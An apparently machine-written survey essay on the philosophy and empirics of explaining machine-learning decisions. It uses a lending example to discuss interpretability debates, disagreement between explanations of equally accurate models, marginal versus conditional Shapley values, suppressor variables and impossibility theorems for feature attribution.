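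Several of the lender's problems can be solved this way. A regulator worried about discrimination can compare how often Q wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from different groups. Someone who wants accurate predictions can check Q's track record. Even the arbitrary choice of Q can be detected without reading any formulas, because 40 good models give different decisions on the second applicant. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a similar position in medicine, called reliabilism, which puts accuracy ahead of explainability. Its defenders want doctors to judge a model by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

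Experiments give Krishnan some support. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) values an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision, and reanalyses two earlier studies of people working with an AI this way. In one, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, participants judged the sentiment of a text. Most of the explanations had almost no potential to improve on what people could already do without them, and they did not help. A developer could have discovered this beforehand by testing people without explanations.

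That measure leaves out any value an explanation has apart from improving decisions. Fleisher holds that anyone who deprives people of a loan, a job or their freedom owes them the reasons for it. If so, a lender that proved its model accurate and fair would still owe the second applicant the reasons for its decision. Pedeferri (2021), summarising Krishnan's paper, agrees that the terms need clearer definitions but also wants to protect people's right to know how others assess them. Fleisher responds to the complaint about definitions by basing them all on understanding, so that a model is interpretable to someone who can understand it well enough.

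Krishnan responds to the claim that people are entitled to reasons by arguing that a causal account of how a network reached its output need not contain any reasons. As Pedeferri puts it, this would be like asking people why they gave an answer and hearing about their neurons. This is a good objection to tracing signals through a network, but it is weaker in the lending example because Q's formula at least identifies the facts that counted. The applicant needs those facts to judge whether they were good reasons.

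The reply also limits what the argument from idealisation can justify. Fleisher requires the reasons a lender gives to be true, and says a lender fails the applicant if it blames low income when something else determined the decision. A simplified explanation can meet this requirement if it leaves out only minor influences. "Your income was too low" meets it for the first applicant, but not for the second if the question is why others with the same income got loans.

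Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability. The argument is strongest against general demands for explanations with no stated purpose. It is weaker when the purpose is to know the reason for a decision, because only an explanation can serve that purpose.

### Two threats to objectivity

Räz accepts that explanations vary with the audience, but sees two ways they could lose objectivity. If an explanation succeeds whenever its audience feels satisfied, its success is subjective. And if it can contain falsehoods for the sake of clarity, it may no longer fit the facts. Räz thinks neither danger is entirely avoidable. A complete history of a decision, including all the training data and every step of training, would be true but would explain nothing, because nobody could grasp it. An account that everyone can follow, though, may not be true of the model.

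The first danger already affects how researchers evaluate their methods. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that the developers of layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular method for explaining image models, supported it mostly with experiments on how good its explanations looked. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools for spotting fake reviews, describes a dilemma in which explanations faithful to the model could strike users as opaque or arbitrary, while those that users found helpful and persuasive might have little to do with what the model did.

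A pragmatist can let the audience set the standard for an explanation without letting it decide whether the explanation meets that standard. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, treats explanation as a game in which the players gradually refine their answers. The person asking sets limits on how much error, complexity and irrelevance to accept. An applicant may accept an explanation that is wrong about 10% of Q's decisions, but can't decide whether the actual error rate is 6% or 12%. This deals with much of the first danger, but P still counts as an explanation of Q for anyone who accepts a 12% error rate, so the applicant also has to say which mistakes matter.

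The usual defence against the second danger is to label simplifications as such. Räz calls this a minimal requirement, and warns that later users often drop the labels and treat an idealised account as the real one. Labels also work less well for lay people than for experts. A lay explanation can mislead if it doesn't mention what it leaves out, but can overwhelm if it mentions everything. Expert guidance suited to each person would solve this, but would cost much more.

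With only two features, the lender could easily give a full account: "Your income lowered your score, and so did your good account history." It might still prefer the short version, because the applicant is more likely to dispute the full one. The lender could give the same short explanation for the applicant's benefit or its own, so the label matters even when the omission looks harmless.

Räz also points out that switching from a complicated model to a simpler one can let the lender explain its decisions more truthfully while making its predictions of repayment less accurate. Where simple models are just as accurate, Räz agrees with Rudin that developers should prefer them.

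### One question or several

Asking why Q refused a loan is different from asking why the lender has Q at all. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, uses the data, the training method and the initial settings to explain why training produced one function and not another. For example, face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training images mostly showed people with lighter skin, and knowing this suggested a remedy. A random seed might be an equally true explanation of why the lender has Q, but it would not justify the lender's having it.

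Whether it matters that a model is arbitrary therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation. The engineer checking Q's arithmetic can ignore the fact that P was equally accurate. That fact matters a great deal to an economist who wants to know whether a good account history makes people more likely to repay, because P and Q support opposite answers. Pluralism allows different answers to different questions, but at most one of these answers to the economist's question can be right, even if each comes from a faithful explanation of its own model.

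Räz hopes that philosophers and computer scientists will eventually agree on a limited set of reasonable requests, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but nobody has produced such a list yet. Even a complete list wouldn't settle which request a lender has to answer. A lender that wants to avoid complaints can always explain Q's arithmetic and present that as its answer to the applicant. Sullivan's first check covers the purpose an explanation should have as well as the one it does have. Deciding what purpose it should have requires an argument about what the lender owes the applicant, not just a fact about what somebody wants.

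## How much explanations change between equally accurate models

P and Q were built to contradict each other, so they can't show how often real models do. Researchers using credit, insurance, medical and other data have found rates of disagreement from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted as a disagreement and how close in accuracy two models had to be to count as equally good.

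### Credit and insurance models

Brunet and colleagues did an early systematic study using three public datasets, which recorded missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and drivers' insurance claims. They trained 1,224 models on each dataset, using three random seeds for each of 408 combinations of model type (logistic regression or one of two kinds of neural network) and settings. They kept the 36 models that ranked unseen cases best. To isolate the effect of the seed, they also trained the best combination 100 more times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

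They then calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people and compared every pair of models within each set. Two explanations disagreed if their three largest Shapley values belonged to different features or differed in sign. A contradiction required a feature in the top three or five of at least one explanation to have the opposite sign in the other. Every model's Shapley values came from the same random samples, so identical models would have received identical explanations.

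Each range in the table covers two versions of the Shapley value, one comparing a person with the average applicant and the other with 100 real cases.

| Models compared | Measure | Credit card | Loan delinquency | Driver insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 best | Top three disagree | 79.4–83.5% | 59.9–66.9% | 76.6–78.4% |
| 36 best | A top-five feature changes sign | 54.9–62.7% | 19.5–29.0% | 23.6–34.2% |
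| 100 seeds | Top three disagree | 51.1–72.1% | 35.6–54.1% | 43.4–48.1% |
| 100 seeds | A top-five feature changes sign | 9.3–20.1% | 10.4–13.5% | 0.6–2.5% |

Changing only the seed often altered the list of main reasons, but it reversed a reason much less often. The 36 best models differed in model type and settings as well as seed, and their seeds also determined which part of the data each model trained on.

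Some of these contradictions are weaker than the one between P and Q, where account history moves the first applicant's score by a full point in opposite directions. A pair would count even if a feature were the second most important in one explanation and had only a tiny opposite effect in the other. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how often the same feature has strong and opposite effects in two models.

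The averages also don't show how the contradictions are distributed across people. A rate of 10% could mean that, for each applicant, about one model in twenty reverses some feature, or that models split evenly on a fifth of applicants and agree on the rest. The second case would be much more worrying for a lender, though the lender could at least identify those applicants in advance.

### Why agreement on decisions is not enough

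With the threshold set to accept half of all applicants, pairs of models in the study reached different decisions on only 4.35% to 12.7% of applicants, too few to account for most of the disagreement in the table.

A prediction depends on the value of the model's function at one point, while an explanation also depends on the function's shape. P, Q and R all give the first applicant a score of −2, but an extra unit of income adds one point under P, three under Q and two under R. The models were trained to get the scores right, which constrains their slopes only indirectly. Brunet and colleagues found the same thing in small networks trained on artificial data with two features. The best networks were all between 93.3% and 93.6% accurate. For one input, they gave almost the same prediction, but their slopes there pointed in very different directions.

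Disagreement between models about an applicant's predicted risk is only sometimes a useful warning that the explanation is unstable too. On the loan data, the correlation between disagreement in predictions and agreement in explanations ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so a lender could have used disagreement in predictions to catch some of the unstable explanations. On the credit card and insurance data, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to 0.23, so the warning would have been nearly useless.

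### Different types of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* covers 24 datasets and five types of model, four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, all with default settings. It looks only at the 68.3% of test cases where all five made the same prediction, and compares how each pair of models ranked the features. The comparison uses a rank correlation, which equals 1 for identical rankings and averages zero for unrelated ones.

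Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons, though they had no overlap in only 8.0%. On US census data, the main features in explanations of income predictions were marital status, family relationship and occupation for boosted trees, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have seen a warning sign only in the logistic regression explanation.

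The study attributes the gap to the type of model, but part of its evidence is weak. Explanations of boosted trees trained with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. However, Bensmail (2026) points out in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* that boosted trees don't vary with the seed unless the developer has each tree use a random part of the data. With default settings, the study was probably comparing identical models. When Bensmail turned on this random sampling in a cancer study, the explanations were still very similar (an average of 0.984 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), so the conclusion may well be right for boosted trees. It is less secure for neural networks, because 34.4% of comparisons between two networks fell below 0.5 in a smaller experiment, close to the 40% to 49% for models of different types.

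The main experiment also used different explanation methods for different model types, calculating Shapley values exactly for trees and estimating them from samples for logistic regression. When the researchers used LIME for both types on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. They think this is because LIME fits a weighted sum to every model, which makes different types look more alike.

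The paper also offers a proof that the gap remains however much data there is, provided the outcome depends on an interaction between features. For example, education might raise income more for people with long experience, and an ordinary logistic regression has no term for that. However, with enough data, the missing interaction would usually make logistic regression measurably less accurate too. The two models would then still disagree, but they would no longer be equally good under a strict definition.

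### Variation from the explanation method

Brunet and colleagues avoided one source of variation by reusing the same random samples. In practice, a firm that runs the same explanation software twice on one model may get two different explanations. SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, estimates what a model would do without a feature by filling in values from a set of background cases, and a different random choice of those cases gives a different estimate.

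In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed five times with the explanation settings fixed, then varied the explanation seed five times with the model fixed. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explanation method did. On two datasets with about 45,000 cases each, rerunning the explanation method changed them more.

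One of the large datasets was the loan delinquency data that Brunet and colleagues had used. On that data, two runs on the same transformer, a type of neural network, gave different top-three features 49% of the time with 100 background cases. The top feature changed in 42.9% of comparisons, compared with 4% to 6% on the two small datasets.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a German loan applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with 94% probability. The main reasons were the loan amount, existing loans and loan duration in one run, but savings, the state of the checking account and credit history in another. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

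More computation removes much of this noise. With 1,600 background cases instead of 100, the top three changed in 19% of comparisons rather than 49%. Explaining 9,000 cases with 100 background cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion, using 1,600 would take under three minutes per applicant, which is surely practical for the people a lender refuses. Retraining noise is harder to remove, because each retrained model really does treat the applicant differently.

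Apicella and colleagues tested which sources of randomness in retraining change explanations most. They used four attribution methods to compare pairs of networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of their most important features than networks that differed only in the order of the training examples or in dropout. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

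### Gene panels and the choice of settings

Biologists often want the explanation more than the prediction, because the genes a model relies on are candidates for further study. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue, using 100 divisions of the patients into training and test sets and 100 settings of the penalty on large coefficients. Models with strong and weak penalties differed by 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for the strong-penalty models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and never for the weak-penalty ones. The gene CCK was in the top 50 for the strong-penalty models in 2 divisions, and for the weak-penalty ones in 87.

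Researchers commonly try a range of penalties, average the resulting explanations and report the top-ranked genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this twice on the same data, once with a range centred on strong penalties and once with one centred on weak penalties. The average accuracies differed by 0.06 points. Each researcher's two lists of ten genes for follow-up shared an average of 6.8 genes. After Bensmail removed 25 genes that all the models relied on, which a researcher would treat as already known, the two lists shared an average of only 2.4.

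The differences were systematic, unlike those from a random seed. The centre of a researcher's range predicted fairly well which model the final list would resemble. But the averaged list often didn't describe any model. With a more conventional range, 43 of the 50 researchers reported a list that combined the typical genes of both kinds of model more fully than any single model they had trained did.

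Bensmail also rebuilt a published procedure that uses the activity of 22,835 genes in 915 tumour samples to predict which tumours resist radiation, and ran it on 20 different resamples. Any two of the resulting models shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Two models explained on the same 40 patients agreed no better, while one model explained on two separate groups of 40 gave nearly the same list both times, so the choice of patients does not account for the disagreement. The models' ability to rank cases varied from 0.75 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. Some models may therefore have been better than others, but this is hard to tell with only 183 patients in each test set.

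### What raises and lowers the figures

Whether two explanations count as nearly identical or as different can depend entirely on the similarity measure. If two models rank ten features identically except that the third and fourth change places, their rank correlation is 0.99, but they share only two of their top three features, so a measure that requires the top three to match counts them as disagreeing. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments on loan delinquency data, a measure based on the distance between the two sets of Shapley values found essentially no disagreement above its reference level. In the same comparisons, the top three features changed 10% to 65% of the time, depending on the model and on which of three methods was used to choose the background cases.

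Measures can also miss a real contradiction. Comparing P's and Q's top two features without checking their signs would show perfect agreement.

Longer lists of features are more likely to differ in at least one place. When Brunet and colleagues looked at five features instead of three, the rate of contradictions on the loan data rose from 2.4% to 10.4% for models that differed only in their seed. But longer lists can also make explanations look more alike if the measure is the share of features in common. In the radiation study, two models shared about a fifth of their top 50 genes and nearly three quarters of their top 500.

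An attribution also depends on what the applicant is compared with. For the credit card models that differed only in their seed, 51.1% of top-three lists disagreed when applicants were compared with 100 real cases, and 72.1% disagreed when they were compared with the average applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports a related effect within a single model. Comparing a refused applicant with accepted applicants who had more similar histories of late payment made revolving credit the largest factor, although neither the applicant's record nor the model had changed. If a study lets this comparison vary between models, it will count differences caused by the comparison as differences caused by the models.

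Correlated features should increase contradictions, because models can shift weight between them with little loss of accuracy. The experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it. When Bensmail compressed the genes into uncorrelated combinations, the distinct groups of explanations merged into one, but the compression also discarded much of the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports 27 good models of wine quality, from two different families, that all had the same top feature for every test case when explained with LIME. The paper suggests that this fairly simple dataset has little redundancy. However, SHAP's explanations varied more between models.

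Studies differ in which models they count as equally good. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers usually tailor the definition to their purpose, and that some measure performance on the training data and others on unseen data. Brunet and colleagues took a fixed number of top models, however large the performance gap between the first and the last. In the study of 24 datasets, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models. A lender with enough test cases to confirm the difference would have a good reason to prefer the tree-based models.

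Bensmail's models are closer in accuracy than those, though not quite tied. The strong-penalty models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions of the data. The average error rate was about 1.6%, so the 0.21-point difference in accuracy is roughly an eighth of all the errors. Choosing a weak penalty would therefore be careless more than arbitrary, because it means passing over a slightly better model.

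A stricter definition would not necessarily make the explanations agree. It would bring them closer together in the lending example, because the ellipse of good models shrinks around R, but separately trained neural networks may be far apart even when their accuracies are almost identical. Apicella and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points and found that, on image data, the overlap between the networks' attributions barely changed.

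### Comparison with people

A lender could object that loan officers are inconsistent too. Brunet and colleagues agree that people's decisions and reasons fluctuate arbitrarily, and suggest comparing them with models, but they give no data. For a fair comparison, several officers would decide the same applications and give their main reasons, then repeat some of them weeks later without seeing their first answers. Differences between officers would correspond to differences between models, and changes in one officer's answers would correspond to differences between reruns of the explanation software. Until someone collects such data, we can't tell from a contradiction rate of 10% or 20% whether models are better or worse than the people they replace.

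### Measuring contradictions in deployed systems

All these experiments used models the researchers had trained themselves, so they don't show how often a real applicant who was refused credit would have received a contradictory reason from another model the lender could have used. The notice of principal reasons that US credit law requires after a refusal is a natural unit for measuring this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary, which says that the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and that the notice must not leave out any principal reason.

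A regulator could ask lenders to keep every model that passed their own tests before deployment. It would then compare these models on a large common set of past borrowers and discard any that were measurably worse. For a random sample of refused applicants whom all the remaining models would also refuse, it would produce a notice from each model, using the lender's usual software and the same comparison group. It would also rerun the software on the deployed model to measure how much the reasons change through sampling noise alone. A contradiction would be serious if a principal reason on the applicant's actual notice counted in the applicant's favour under another model, by more than this noise could explain.

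The regulator should report the share of applicants affected and, for each applicant, the share of models that contradict their notice, so that an average does not hide a few badly affected people. If the true rate at one lender were 1%, a sample of about 9,500 refused applicants would normally give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of it. The regulator would need to repeat this at many lenders, because the rates Brunet and colleagues found differed by a factor of 100 between one set-up and another.

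## Whether feature attribution gives one answer for one model

One model can have several exact Shapley explanations for the same applicant, so unlimited computation would remove the sampling noise but not the ambiguity. Under Q, these explanations differ on whether account history counted for or against the first applicant.

### Calculating a Shapley value by hand

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a fair way for a group of players to divide what they earn together. It starts from a function v(S), the amount that any subset S of the players would earn on their own. Imagine that the players join one at a time, each adding something to the total. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add, over all possible orders of joining. For player i in a group of n, this is

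φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every subset S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S join before i.

To explain a model, developers treat features as players and let v(S) be the score to expect when only the features in S are known. Two features can join in only two orders, so income's share is

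½ · [ v(income) − v(nothing) ] + ½ · [ v(both) − v(account history) ].

For the first applicant, v(both) is the actual score of −2, and v(nothing) is the average score of 0. The other two values depend on what the lender substitutes for the missing feature. If account history is missing, there are two common rules for choosing a substitute:

- The **marginal rule** draws replacement values from all applicants, whatever their income.
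- The **conditional rule** draws them only from applicants with the same income.

Under the marginal rule, the average replacement is 0 for either feature, so v(income) is 3 × (−1) − 0 = −3 and v(account history) is 0 − (−1) = +1. Income's share is ½ · (−3 − 0) + ½ · (−2 − 1) = −3, which leaves +1 for account history.

The conditional rule uses the correlation of 0.9. If the features are jointly normal, applicants with an income of −1 have an average account history of −0.9, and applicants with an account history of −1 have an average income of −0.9. So v(income) is −3 + 0.9 = −2.1, and v(account history) is −2.7 + 1 = −1.7. Income's share is ½ · (−2.1) + ½ · (−2 + 1.7) = −1.2, which leaves −0.8 for account history.

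| Model | Income, marginal rule | Account history, marginal rule | Income, conditional rule | Account history, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | −3 | +1 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| R | −2 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

The marginal rule gives each feature its coefficient times the applicant's value, as in the original lending table. The conditional rule nearly removes the disagreement between the models, but it gives account history a share of −0.9 under R, which doesn't use account history. Switching from the marginal to the conditional rule also changes account history's share under Q from +1 to −0.8, for the same model and applicant. That reversal is almost as large as the one between P and Q.

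The conditional rule does not bring the models' attributions closer together for every applicant. For the second applicant, at (−0.4, 0.4), it lowers income's share by 0.36 and raises account history's by 0.36 under all three models, so their attributions differ as much as before. Under Q, account history's share changes from −0.4 to −0.04, which almost hides Q's penalty for a good account history.

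### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley's method is the only one with certain attractive properties. For example, the shares add up to the total, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Developers often cite this uniqueness as a reason to trust Shapley explanations. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the uniqueness holds only once somebody has chosen the value function v, and that different choices give very different results.

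They object to the conditional rule because it can give a share to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict how diabetes would progress from ten facts about each patient. The model did not use seven of the ten, but the conditional rule gave those seven non-zero shares. This could mislead an auditor: if the law barred lenders from using account history, R would comply, but account history's share of −0.9 would look like evidence of a violation.

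Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Real income and account history tend to move together, but an engineer can enter a different income into R and leave account history unchanged, and only the entered numbers cause R's output. So to find out what one input does, we should change it without adjusting the others to match, as the marginal rule does. This argument requires no assumptions about what causes what outside the computer.

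The 2017 paper that introduced the SHAP software defined v with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is the correct definition, so they oppose efforts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional rule more accurately.

*shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, objects that the marginal rule runs the model on implausible combinations of features, where the model's output has little practical meaning. For the first applicant, about 16% of the replacement account histories would be at least one standard deviation above average, but fewer than one in 100,000 real applicants with the same income have such a good history. This isn't a problem for P, Q or R, because each applies the same formula to every input. But a neural network's output could be almost anything in a region with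 no training data, and two equally accurate networks could differ most there.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the further argument that only the conditional rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use the rule to work out what to expect after learning a fact about somebody, but it doesn't address Janzing and colleagues' question, which is what happens when an input changes.

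The conditional rule is also harder to apply. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so developers have to approximate it. Sundararajan and Najmi show a problem with using the training data directly. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same income or the same account history as the first applicant, replacement values can come only from that applicant. Both features then get a share of −1 under P, Q and R. Developers can avoid this by including people with similar values, but the shares then depend on how similar those values have to be.

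*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two rules should depend on the purpose, because the marginal rule is faithful to the model while the conditional rule is faithful to the correlations in the data.

One test of the marginal rule used a logistic regression trained to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were replaced with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because replacing a feature in a weighted sum with its average removes exactly its marginal share. The test confirms that the marginal rule describes the model, but not that applicants who made these changes would default less.

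For the conditional rule, they used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and an artificial outcome that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. The conditional rule found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes the lasso had dropped. However, the marginal rule did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculations for the conditional rule took six hours.

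Spreading credit across correlated features helps when a model may have dropped the feature that matters, but it misleads in the lending example. R already has the right formula for repayment, yet the conditional rule makes account history look almost as important as income. An attribution can therefore reflect correlations in the data without reflecting what makes people repay.

Conditional shares also depend on which unused features are on the list of features to explain. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list, body mass index received a share and the other features became less important, although the model had not changed. Similarly, income's share under R is −2 if income is the only feature on the list and −1.1 if account history is also there. Chen and colleagues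 consider this useful because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

The two rules agree when features are independent, but even then the result may not match what people mean by importance. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a family of simple models with two yes/no features. One member of the family has these outputs:

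| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. Yet for the case (1, 1), with all four combinations equally likely, the Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, so the effects cancel. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the choice of v. They keep Shapley's formula but propose a new v, which they connect with logic-based explanations, which look for sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A defender of the usual v can reply that it correctly measures changes in the average output, and that finding which features guarantee an output is a different task.

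### Features that help without predicting anything

Suppose a lender wants to estimate applicants' regular pay, z. Their payslips show total pay, x₁ = z + d, where d is a one-off bonus, and also list the bonus separately, x₂ = d. Regular pay and the bonus are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The bonus alone doesn't help predict regular pay, and the best prediction from the total alone has an expected squared error of 0.5. Together they determine z exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = z.

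Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature, even though it has no connection with the outcome.

For someone with average regular pay (z = 0) and a bonus one unit above average, total pay x₁ and bonus x₂ are both 1. The marginal rule assigns +1 to total pay and −1 to the bonus, while the conditional rule assigns +0.25 and −0.25. Each correctly describes the model x₁ − x₂ in its own way, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that people with large bonuses tend to have low regular pay.

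Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a two-outcome version of this problem. They derived formulas for the results of many popular methods, most of which gave the suppressor some importance whenever it shared noise with the useful feature. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found the same problem with SHAP, LIME and several other methods. It also warns that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary widely between applications.

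A medical example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows how misleading such an explanation could be. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise,

and 15% of patients have diabetes. Suppose the reading is 130. Using their figures, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 units, and below 0.1% after 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which somebody could misread as advice to eat more.

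Martin and Haufe's alternative uses a diagram of what causes what. When it calculates the importance of breakfast, it treats the glucose reading as if somebody had set it by hand. A reading set by hand contains no information about diabetes, so knowing about the breakfast doesn't change the estimate, and breakfast gets a share of zero. The method requires causal knowledge that data alone generally can't supply. It also measures relevance to the disease, so a doctor who wants to know why a model gave this patient a low risk still needs to know about the breakfast.

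A simpler remedy is to compare each feature with the model's output separately. One such method, Pattern, uses their covariance and gives the bonus a score of zero. But in the lending example, it would give income and account history scores of 1.9 and 1.9 under P, 2.1 and 1.7 under Q, and 2 and 1.8 under R. These scores mostly reflect the correlation between the features and would hardly help distinguish the models. Looking at one feature at a time can also miss combinations. For example, if an outcome occurs when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, the coins together determine the outcome even though neither predicts it alone.

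### The call for a standard of correctness

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, believe that problems like these arise because researchers usually invent an explanation method first and then look for uses, without defining what a correct explanation would be. For example, the paper that introduced LIME did not define which features LIME should highlight. Without such a definition, "importance" means whatever the method measures, so nothing could show that the method is wrong.

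They argue that the usual checks do not fill this gap:

- **Axioms.** Rules such as "a feature that the model ignores gets zero" are useful sanity checks, but a method can pass them without being useful for any particular purpose.
- **Removal tests.** Many researchers check an explanation by removing the important features and seeing whether predictions get worse. Removing the bonus does make predictions of regular pay worse, so the test would support an explanation that calls the bonus important.
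- **Human judgement.** Experts may reject a correct explanation because it relies on a pattern they don't know about, or accept a wrong one because it fits their beliefs.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the outcome. They think explanations need this property if people are to use them to find faults in models and data, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world.

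Their argument also shows a limit of simple models. Anyone can read the formula x₁ − x₂, but they can't tell from it whether bonuses predict low pay or merely correct the total. Similarly, a hiring model that puts weight on sex may be using it to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. Rudin is right that a simple model is a complete explanation of its own calculations, but to understand why a feature is in the formula, we also need to know how the data arose.

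The proposed standard doesn't suit every question, though. Changing the bonus changes the output of x₁ − x₂, so an engineer should expect an explanation of that model to include the bonus. The standard is also weak in the lending example. Account history is associated with repayment because it is correlated with income, so every attribution in the table above meets the standard, including the share of −0.9 under R. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient, and accept that different users need different definitions of correctness.

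They recommend that researchers find out what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers should analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data with known answers before trying to improve qualities such as robustness.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

An attribution may be less informative than it seems, even to someone who cares only about the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who knows the attribution for one case and wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed. For instance, the user might have to decide whether a small increase in an applicant's income would raise or lower their score.

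Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a reference group. It is linear, in their sense, if a feature's share depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

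Suppose the user has some procedure for deciding between "rises" and "falls" from the attribution. Its sensitivity and specificity are the lowest rates at which it gives the right answer for any rising model and for any falling model. Under the theorem's conditions, every procedure satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Guessing by coin toss scores 0.5 on each measure, and always answering "rises" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so both strategies total 1. No procedure based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

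If income is a model's only feature, completeness makes income's share equal to the applicant's score minus the average score. Two such models could both give the applicant a score of −2 and have an average score of 0, so income's share is −2 in both. Yet near the applicant's income, one model's score could rise as income increases while the other's falls, as long as their scores elsewhere keep both averages at 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model behaves that way and gives the feature that number as its share.

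The theorem's first main condition is that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and the reference group includes people outside the range of changes that interests the user. The second is that the family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour under consideration near the applicant with different straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but weighted sums are not, because their slopes are the same everywhere. If the first applicant knows that Q is a weighted sum, they can find its exact coefficients, 3 and −1, by dividing the marginal shares of −3 and +1 by the feature values of −1 and −1. Someone who knew the correlation could also recover the coefficients from the conditional shares, but small errors in those shares could grow tenfold.

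The theorem does not cover the conditional rule, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect that a similar result could be proved for it. It also does not cover some attribution methods, such as the model's slope at the applicant's position, which reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change. Finally, the theorem concerns the worst case among all the models in the family, so it leaves open whether attributions are informative about the networks that training usually produces.

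The experiments on trained networks used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

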